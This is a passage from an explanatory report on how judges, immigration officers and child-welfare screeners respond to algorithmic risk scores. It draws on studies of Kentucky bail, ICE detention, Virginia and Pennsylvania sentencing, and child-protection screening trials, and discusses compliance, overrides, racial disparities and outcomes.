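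Suppose that a needless detention does one unit of harm and a missed offense three, and that the judge feels one extra unit for any mistake made against advice:

| Tool's advice | Felt cost of a needless detention | Felt cost of a missed offense | Judge detains if risk exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Release | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Detain | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The percentages in the last column apply to the judge's own estimate of the risk, updated with any information the recommendation reveals. At an estimate of 22 percent, the judge ought to release the defendant but will detain if the tool recommends detention, wasting the judge's private information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

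In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a lenient recommendation makes a needless detention worse for the judge. In Albright's, nobody notices needless detentions, so the recommendation works by making a missed offense less bad for the judge. They also disagree about whether the pull toward the recommendation is harmful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model it must be, because the judge's priorities were right to begin with. But Kentucky's legislature thought its judges were too strict, and for a designer with that view, the recommendation is meant to pull judges toward leniency, though the designer's intention may not be the right standard for judging harm.

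The model implies that the best advice for a tool to give is often different from the decision it should make alone. In one example, the judge and the tool each have half of the relevant information. With the harms above, a tool deciding alone should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 25 percent. A tool advising a judge should recommend detention only above 50 percent, because the judge will already allow for the greater harm of a missed offense. If judges are also afraid to defy that recommendation, the tool should make it even less often.

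McLaughlin and Spiess also propose that the tool give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. The judge can then infer that the risk is somewhere in the middle, and has no recommendation to go against. People may read a recommendation into a risk score, so a tool that shows scores would have to withhold them in borderline cases. That loses some information, but in the cases where the tool is least useful. Kentucky's law instead gave no recommendation for the defendants with the highest scores.

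In a follow-up, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that its advice would sway them only where they were uncertain. With it, they outperformed both people alone and the best algorithm alone. This supports aiming advice at the cases where people need it, though participants had little reason to fear blame because the decisions were hypothetical.

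### What judges did with their remaining latitude

The Kentucky law had a large effect on bail decisions at first. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory. But *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Albright's estimates average over two years, so they could include both a strong early response and a weaker later one.

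The blame theory doesn't easily explain the fading, because the law still gave judges the same protection. Perhaps the protection proved weaker than they had hoped, or they learned how little they had to do to override a recommendation.

According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), pretrial release rose by only 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. The rise was also much smaller than the 13-point change in money bail, partly because some people who were spared bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

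The same brief found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. Large local differences persisted after the state replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. According to *Justice on a Budget*, 17 percent of defendants in Boyd County were released without financial conditions in 2018, compared with 65 percent in neighboring Lawrence County. The counties may have had different mixes of cases, but a difference that large suggests that which judge a defendant got still mattered a great deal.

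Judges can widen racial gaps by overriding recommendations unevenly, even when everyone at a given risk level gets the same recommendation. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that this happened in Kentucky both between counties and within them. Judges in counties with larger white populations responded more to the new recommendation, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from it. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

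Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after adjusting for differences in regional trends. The two findings are compatible because Albright studied the bail that judges set, while Stevenson studied who stayed in jail. Stevenson's regional adjustment also removes much of any gap due to differences between counties.

Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges, through a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) found that the program cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The program covered less serious cases than the 2011 law did, so the results are not directly comparable, but it avoided the problem of judges returning to old habits.

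### Immigration detention: removing the word "release"

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a recommendation to push decisions toward detention instead. Its officers use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain or release people facing deportation. The tool could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it wanted the tool to match an executive order on border security.

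In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. President Trump had signed the executive order months earlier, so the order alone would not explain a sudden drop in June.

Officers had the same formal authority to order a release after the change. Before it, they overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Once nearly everyone received a recommendation to detain, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they did. By editing its software, the agency changed the outcome for about one person in twenty.

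Hausman could not fully separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of changes the agency made to the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. The Kentucky study, in which the scoring stayed fixed, is better evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to supervisors, which may explain why they deferred so completely to recommendations to detain. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of such recommendations.

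*The Human Factor*, which examined 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, found that the rate at which officers disagreed with the tool also moved with the electoral cycle. ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm in those years. Few people outside an agency would notice another revision, and Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about these changes as about any other change of policy.

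## Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania: judges with aims the tool leaves out

Sentencing judges may consider how much blame a person deserves and what would deter others, as well as the risk of a new crime. The risk tools that many states give them predict only reoffending, so a judge can accept a tool's prediction and still have a reason to reject the recommendation that comes with it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia judges departed from the state's tool in systematic ways, "suggestive of alternative objectives". The tool affected their sentences but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

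### A tool for freeing prison beds

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk* describes a fear that the extra prison time would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. To make room, the state set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a tool to select them.

The commission launched the tool statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The score is meant to predict whether the person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The official ticks a box labeled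 "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" only if the score falls below a cut-off. The alternative is probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail.

Judges who depart from the guidelines must explain why in writing. But for a low-risk defendant, both the ordinary sentence and the diversion comply with the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Kentucky's bail judges had to give at least a brief reason by phone. Prosecutors have this latitude too, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, many of which include a negotiated sentence.

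### Sentences moved, but the totals did not

Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and guideline sentences, and the researchers found no sign that officials had adjusted scores to push people across the line. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it appeared.

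This comparison cannot show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall, because it includes only people sentenced after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac therefore also used a difference-in-differences design, with ineligible defendants as the comparison group. Across about 65,000 felony convictions, Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates rises of 1.0 percentage point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years, neither clearly different from zero. The standard errors are consistent with falls of at most about 0.7 points in incarceration and 0.3 points in reconviction, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Officials scored only about 70 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible, which dilutes the estimates somewhat.

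The 2019 draft reported the small rise in reoffending as statistically significant. The appendix still shows a significant rise of 1.6 points when the three-year period begins at release instead of at sentencing. A modest increase in crime is therefore possible, though the main estimate does not establish one.

Incarceration stayed level because judges became harsher toward defendants who did not get the recommendation. The commission had intended the tool only to lower sentences, but withholding a recommendation also influences judges if they know what its absence means. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

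Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the unintended effect of shortening sentences for rape. A high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence and a low score changes nothing, yet rape sentences became about 24 percent shorter after the tool's launch. Sentences for sexual assault rose, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*. Their preferred explanation for the fall in rape sentences is that a low score protects a lenient judge from public anger if the person reoffends. Several judges suggested this in interviews, and it matches Albright's account of the role of blame in Kentucky, but Stevenson and Doleac did not test it directly.

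### Why judges spared the young

Age counts heavily in the Virginia risk score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations add only nine. Young people do reoffend more often, so the weight makes sense for prediction. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they see immature and impulsive people as less to blame.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the result for defendants under 23, since the tradition of leniency does not extend to people in their late twenties. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

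| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | In practice | With full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

These figures are from the 2019 draft. In the *Online Appendix*, four other ways of simulating compliance give increases of between 8 and 16 points in the chance of incarceration. All of these increases are relative to older defendants. Full compliance would have diverted mostly older people from jail, which would have accounted for part of the 15-point gap.

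The appendix also shows that defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

### A bad prediction or a different aim

A researcher who looked only at risk would conclude that these judges predicted poorly. If the judges also cared about how blameworthy defendants were, that conclusion would reflect *omitted-payoff bias*, which makes people look worse at prediction than they are and so exaggerates the potential gains from replacing them with an algorithm.

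Suppose a judge values preventing a new crime at 10 units and sends someone to prison when the expected benefit exceeds the harm of punishing that person. The judge thinks it worse to imprison a 20-year-old, who is less to blame:

| | 20-year-old | 40-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of reoffending if not imprisoned | 30% | 25% |
| Expected benefit of prison | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Harm of imprisoning this person | 4.0 | 2.0 |
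| Decision | Probation | Prison |

This judge knows both risks exactly, yet frees the riskier defendant and imprisons the safer one. Someone who saw only the risks and the decisions would think the judge had made a mistake, and would calculate that swapping the two sentences would reduce crime without increasing imprisonment. The calculation would be correct, but the judge would still object to the swap.

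Judges who are lenient with young defendants may have an aim the tool leaves out, or they may underestimate how often young people reoffend. Showing them the tool's prediction can help distinguish these explanations, because it should change only the decisions of judges who were mistaken about the risk. In Virginia, most of the leniency remained after the state introduced the tool, which suggests that judges were being lenient on purpose.

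The 4-point rise is harder to interpret. Some judges may have learned that they had been underestimating the risk, while others may have followed the recommendations without realizing how much age contributed to them. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who believes that youth lessens blame, but does not know that it raises the score, may unknowingly give a young defendant a harsher sentence because of age.

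Stevenson and Doleac think that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, and that earlier research has therefore overstated judges' errors. One of their examples is a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law there lets judges consider only the risks of flight and rearrest, which leaves less room for other aims. The study also found that judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. That pattern looks like misjudgment under such a bail law, but it could be proper at sentencing, where the gravity of the offense helps determine the punishment.

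Leniency toward the young also does not explain the results in the mid-Atlantic city, where most bail judges did worse than the tool within every age group. The objection is much stronger for sentencing.

### Did the judges frustrate the tool or correct it?

Virginia wanted to incarcerate fewer nonviolent offenders and to use risk to decide which ones to spare. Leniency toward young defendants served the first goal but worked against the second. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced new felony convictions for up to seven years after sentencing, so this leniency probably led to somewhat more crime. Whether judges were entitled to accept that increase depends on which aims they may legitimately consider in sentencing.

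However, concern for the young cannot explain the larger failure, which was that judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert. Those recommendations went disproportionately to older people. Some judges may have thought the offense deserved jail whatever the risk. Others may have had nowhere to send people. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert low-risk defendants more often in counties with alternatives such as mental health treatment. Prosecutors may also have settled the sentence in a plea deal before the score could matter. The study does not separate these explanations, and the last two have little to do with a judge's aims.

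In the published paper's simulations, strict adherence to the tool would have lowered incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that it would have slightly raised reoffending. They call the simulation tentative because it assumes that jailed defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as released defendants with the same score, an assumption that the selective labels problem makes unsafe.

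The tool's modest accuracy also limited how much judges could achieve by following it. It ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders only 58 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 73 percent for the six pretrial tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with many more inputs, and it reached only 59 percent. They think the figures are low because the defendants were similar, all convicted of fairly minor nonviolent felonies. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, perhaps because they learned little new from them.

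### Race and the courts that used the tool most

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be labeled low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, but they could not rule out a relative increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had the tool.

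The results were worse in the courts where the low-risk label produced the most leniency, with Black defendants becoming about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to similar white defendants. Part of this increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part came from judges showing more leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. This finding is less certain than the statewide one because estimates of how individual courts responded to the tool are noisy.

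Across the state, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The gap remained when the researchers added a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so it does not seem to reflect a difference in risk that the state's tool missed. This check depends on how well the second score predicts risk, and that score came from the model that reached 59 percent.

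Judges' severity toward Black defendants and their leniency toward young defendants are statistically similar, since both are systematic departures from the score. Full compliance, as simulated, would have removed the judge's contribution to each. A state therefore could not preserve the leniency while preventing the severity simply by making judges follow the tool more or less closely.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, with similarly mixed results. Low-risk offenders got much less jail time when judges used the tool, but judges also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall fall, which is compatible with the reduction for low-risk offenders because higher-scoring defendants fared worse.

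### Pennsylvania: a tool that judges ignored

Virginia's judges used their tool selectively, but *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that most judges in Pennsylvania did not use theirs at all. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Judges called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

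Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. It produces a score from 0 to 18 from factors such as age, sex and prior convictions. For defendants at low or high risk, the judge sees a suggestion to seek "Additional Information", which usually means ordering a background report from the probation department. For everyone else, the judge sees "NA". The state's sentencing commission hoped the reports would help judges identify people suited to alternative sentences.

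Research on algorithm aversion usually explains such refusal by people's distrust of algorithms. Pruss rejects that explanation here, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticized this tool. She attributes the refusal to three features of the organization around it:

- Counties already had their own customs about when to order background reports, and the tool did little to change them.
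- The commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool after years of objections, which left judges with very little information.
- The commission had trouble getting information about the tool to judges.

The second of these shows how a reasonable response to criticism can leave a tool with no purpose. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public comments, nearly all negative. An earlier version showed the judge the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows only the two words, which are the same for low and high risk, so a judge cannot tell from them whether the tool points toward leniency or caution.

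The commission also changed what the tool predicts from rearrest to reconviction, because critics argued that arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of marijuana. Black and white Americans are equally likely to use it illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. A tool that predicts arrests therefore measures crime badly. This problem differs from omitted-payoff bias, which would remain even if the tool predicted crime perfectly, because its predictions would still leave out blame.

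Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. Those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so judges in general may use the tool even less. The commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentencing. Ignoring the tool prevented any harm its recommendations might have done, but Pruss warns that the tool could still create hidden work for probation departments and lengthen waits in jail before sentencing. The projections in a 2019 outside audit had assumed that judges would follow the tool in every case.

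### Citing a score when it suits

Judges can also decide for their own reasons and mention the score only when it supports their decision. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about pretrial hearings, which typically last about five minutes. The judges selectively cited risk scores to justify harsher measures when this eased other pressures, including heavy caseloads, a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and critics who might blame them for a bad release.

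In such cases the tool may add nothing to the judge's knowledge of the defendant, but it makes the decision look more objective. A defendant may also find it harder to argue with a number than with a judge's impression. If judges cite high scores but not low ones, the tool will mainly support detention, even if its scores are accurate and balanced. Virginia's sex-offender tool may instead have shielded judges from criticism for leniency, so whether a tool supports detention or leniency probably depends on which decisions judges feel the most need to defend.

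Esthappan relies mainly on judges' own accounts, along with interviews with lawyers and pretrial officers and 50 hours of observation in one court. This evidence shows how judges use scores to justify their decisions, but not how many defendants would have been released without the scores.

Selective citation also makes court records a poor guide to a tool's influence. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. Judges might have made many of the same decisions without the tool. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the tool's advice in 70 percent of the hearings in which the judge had not seen that advice.

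## Child-protection screening: workers who catch the tool's errors

A judge who overrides a risk score rarely learns whether the score was wrong, and researchers can usually only estimate it. At Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, a software fault gave screeners some wrong scores for more than a year, but researchers could later recalculate the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, particularly when the displayed score was too low. Two later randomized trials in other counties tested whether giving staff a score protects children. In one, injuries fell even though staff did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

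### Which reports to investigate

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges certain kinds of abuse, so the county's screeners have discretion mainly over reports of neglect. They investigate about 44 percent of those. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that screeners almost never learn what happened to a family afterward, so they have little chance to improve with experience.

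The score sorts children by predicted risk into 20 groups of equal size, so a child who scores 20 is among the 5 percent at highest risk. The tool's first version, used until November 2018, predicted how likely each child was to be removed from the home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if it did not. Screeners saw the highest score on either prediction for any child in the household. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, although a supervisor could still close the report.

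### What screeners did with wrong scores

Between August 2016 and late 2017, the software sometimes read information in a family's record, such as earlier contact with the child-welfare system, as a zero. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

If screeners had simply followed the display, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was. In fact the chances differed a good deal:

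| Reports | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Labeled mandatory, all | 66% |
| Labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Investigators, who do not see the score, mostly agreed with the screeners about the underestimated families. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to a case for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. These figures cover only families that investigators visited, so they cannot show how many dangerous cases screeners closed.

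Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct ones. Even in the top range, more than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels led to an investigation. One possible reason is that screeners can easily spot a missing history by opening the record. They may also hesitate to close a report with a high score because they would be blamed more for missing a danger than for making a needless visit.

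The corrected score is what the tool would have displayed without the fault. It is also only a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it could still be wrong about the child.

These results also don't prove that anyone noticed an error. Screeners may have given the score little weight and relied on the call and the family's records. Since the correct score comes from the same records, their decisions would then have matched it even if they never noticed an error. This explanation fits well with the finding that, among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

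Screeners still paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, the investigation rate for reports that qualified for the label rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. Screeners most likely used the score as one source of information among several. This protected families from the tool's fault, but it would no longer do so if screeners stopped reading the records themselves.

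### Two findings about racial gaps

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny County workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county has never let the tool decide, so the researchers had to assume a rule, under which every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the display marked as high risk, would be investigated. They replaced the faulty scores with corrected ones.

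| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool (2015–2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool (2016–2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, hypothetical (2016–2018) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers cut the tool's racial gap in investigations by more than half, almost entirely by investigating fewer Black children than they would have by following the tool. They overrode it in both directions for both Black and white children, so they were not consistently favoring one group. In interviews, staff said they assessed the whole report and allowed for what the tool leaves out. AP reported that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

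The size of the reduction depends on the cut-off in the invented rule. Cheng and colleagues chose 15, partly because it would keep the number of investigations close to the actual number. That cut-off gives the tool nearly the largest gap of any from 10 to 20, but workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off in that range.

A smaller gap is also not necessarily a better result, because the danger children face may differ between the groups. The tool predicted the outcomes its designers chose, removal and repeat reports, better than workers did. Cheng and colleagues argue that workers had other aims, including the child's immediate safety. As with Virginia's judges, a researcher who measures only the outcomes the tool was built to predict cannot tell whether people who disagreed with it were making a mistake or pursuing a different aim.

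Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screening decisions on 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's introduction. Screeners had been investigating reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar risk scores and circumstances, the gap had been 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by about half.

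The tool had a 20-point gap of its own, yet it narrowed the gap among workers because of how it treated the highest-scoring reports. Their "mandatory" label, later called the high-risk protocol, makes investigation the default. Before the tool, screeners had closed more of these reports when the child was white. The default raised investigations for both groups but more for white children, so the gap at the top of the scale fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

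The default also seems to have made the reduction in the racial gap last. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened somewhat, much as Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old bail habits. Among high-risk reports, the reduction persisted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that narrowing the gap had harmed children. They counted a closed report as a mistake if a child from that family entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups. These measures depend on later decisions by caseworkers and courts, which may themselves be biased. Two of the three researchers built the tool for the county, but an outside team would probably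 draw similar conclusions about the gap from the same numbers.

The two studies are compatible. Workers' discretion kept the county's gap smaller than the tool's alone would have been, and the default limited that discretion in the cases where the workers' own gap was wide.

### A trial in Colorado: fewer injuries without more compliance

The Allegheny studies measure decisions mainly against the child-welfare system's own records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) used hospital records instead, in a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

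In that county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One member reads the caller's account aloud, others look up records, and the team must agree on whether to investigate. During the trial, the software showed a risk score for about half of households, chosen at random, and withheld it for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams noted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

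The score was similar to Allegheny's and drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It contained nothing about the current allegation. The software made no recommendation and set no default, so teams had full discretion.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. Grimon and Mills therefore rely more on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that proper care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index.

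The clearest change was among the children with the worst outcomes, those in the top 1 percent of the index. Their share fell from 1.5 percent without the score to about 0.6 percent with it. That amounts to around 20 children, and the researchers had not registered this comparison either. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or foster-care placements, but it was too small to rule out substantial changes in placements.

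Taken together, the results make a real benefit likely, though its size is uncertain.

Surprisingly, teams achieved this without shifting their investigations toward children with high scores. They also investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score. Researchers who looked only at how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

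To show that the score changed which children teams investigated, Grimon and Mills look at the children who were not investigated. Suppose 10 of every 100 reported children would end up in the hospital without help, and teams investigate 30 of the 100 whether or not they have the score. If teams without the score miss seven of the 10 and teams with it miss five, the uninvestigated children in the group with the score will have fewer hospital visits. Random assignment makes the two groups equally risky at the start, and no investigator visited these children, so the difference must come from better selection.

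In the trial, among children whose first report did not lead to an investigation, the hospital index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the screening team had the score, although this result falls just short of conventional significance. In a separate check, investigators found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited when the team did not have the score and about 11 percent when it did. The investigators did not have the score themselves, so they are unlikely to have simply looked harder.

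One proposed explanation is that a score summarizing the family's history gives the team more time to think about the new allegation and whether something has changed at home. Without the score, the team has to piece that history together from scattered records in a few minutes.

The teams' written notes give this some support. When teams saw the score, their notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often and included words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", 4.3 points more often. These changes are small, and a statistical model used to predict from the notes whether a team had seen the score did only slightly better than chance.

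If the attention explanation is right, gains should also be larger in complicated cases, and in the trial they were. The fall in the hospital index came almost entirely from reports whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark. The pattern was similar for reports discussed for at least 15 minutes. But the children in these cases were already in more danger, so there was more harm to prevent.

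Another explanation is that teams distinguished the risk a child faces from the benefit of a visit. Consider two invented children:

| | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance with a visit | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long history, investigated last year | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Little history, new danger at home | 12% | 5% | 7 points |

A tool that ranks by risk would send the investigator to the child with the long history, even though a team that wants to prevent the most harm would choose the child with the new danger. The Swedish employment service's algorithm had the same weakness.

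In the Colorado county, 30 percent of children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another may often have added little. State law also forbids an investigation if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score. Teams therefore had good reason not to follow the score closely. But the trial did not measure how much each child would benefit from an investigation, so it cannot show that teams chose which children to investigate on that basis.

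Seeing any score, high or low, might also have reminded teams to take the family's history seriously. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, but they found that children had no better outcomes when a team tried to look up a score and the software failed to provide it, which suggests that the attempt alone did not improve outcomes.

### Estimating what the tool would have done alone

Grimon and Mills also conclude that people and tool together did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because the law did not allow the tool to decide. They estimated it from the group whose teams had no score:

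1. Rank the children by score and assume that the tool would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams did.
2. Where the team and the tool agree, use the child's actual hospital record.
3. Where the team investigated and the tool would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where the tool would have investigated and the team did not, reduce the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit of a visit, and repeat the calculation for a range of benefits.

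Step 3 treats every investigation that the tool would have skipped as useless, so its result is a best case for the tool. Teams with the score still did slightly better than that, unless a visit has an implausibly large benefit, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial gives fairly good evidence that teams with the tool's score did better than teams without it. The evidence also suggests, but does not establish, that teams with the score did better than the tool alone. The test cannot show whether the tool alone does better than teams without the score, because the same assumption that makes the test demanding for teams with the score guarantees that the tool will appear to beat teams without it.

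The county did not adopt a default like Allegheny's for the highest scores, and a comparison based on few children (p = 0.07) suggests that such a default may matter less where workers already use a score well. When teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they left uninvestigated later had a hospital index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A default would have caught some of those children. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so a default would have had much less to prevent.

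Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did. Teams appeared to investigate fewer low-scoring Black children when they had the score, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, too few to estimate the size of that change. The Allegheny data are much better evidence about racial gaps because about half of the reports concern a Black child.

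### Northampton County: decisions that followed the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month randomized trial in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score along with the usual case records. As the tool's designers would expect, children with the highest predicted risk then received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk.

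| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of trial | 4,681 children | 4,752 child referrals |
| Who decides | Teams of about five | Supervisors |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Effect on high-scoring children | No more investigations | More services and foster-care placements |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
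| Racial gaps | Possibly narrower | No evidence of widening |

The difference is probably due partly to the decisions themselves. Whether to visit a family depends heavily on what the caller has just alleged, and the Colorado score contained no information about that. A supervisor choosing which cases to examine more closely is trying to identify the children in the most danger overall, which is closer to what a risk score measures. The Colorado teams also had to agree among themselves, which may have made the score less likely to change their decisions.

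A drop in later reports is weaker evidence of safety than a drop in injuries. Foster placements could account for some of the decline in reports because they remove children from the home that prompted the report. Removal would benefit a child whose home was dangerous, but foster care can also harm children, and fewer reports do not show that each placement was necessary. Grimon and Mills found that the two measures can differ. In Colorado, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, while repeat reports fell by a statistically insignificant 5 percent.

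Both trials found benefits while staff kept their discretion, although decisions followed the score in only one of the two counties. How often staff follow a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

### How workers talk about a score

The Colorado notes contain little of what teams said, but full transcripts exist for meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analyzed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score. The average discussion took about 12 minutes.

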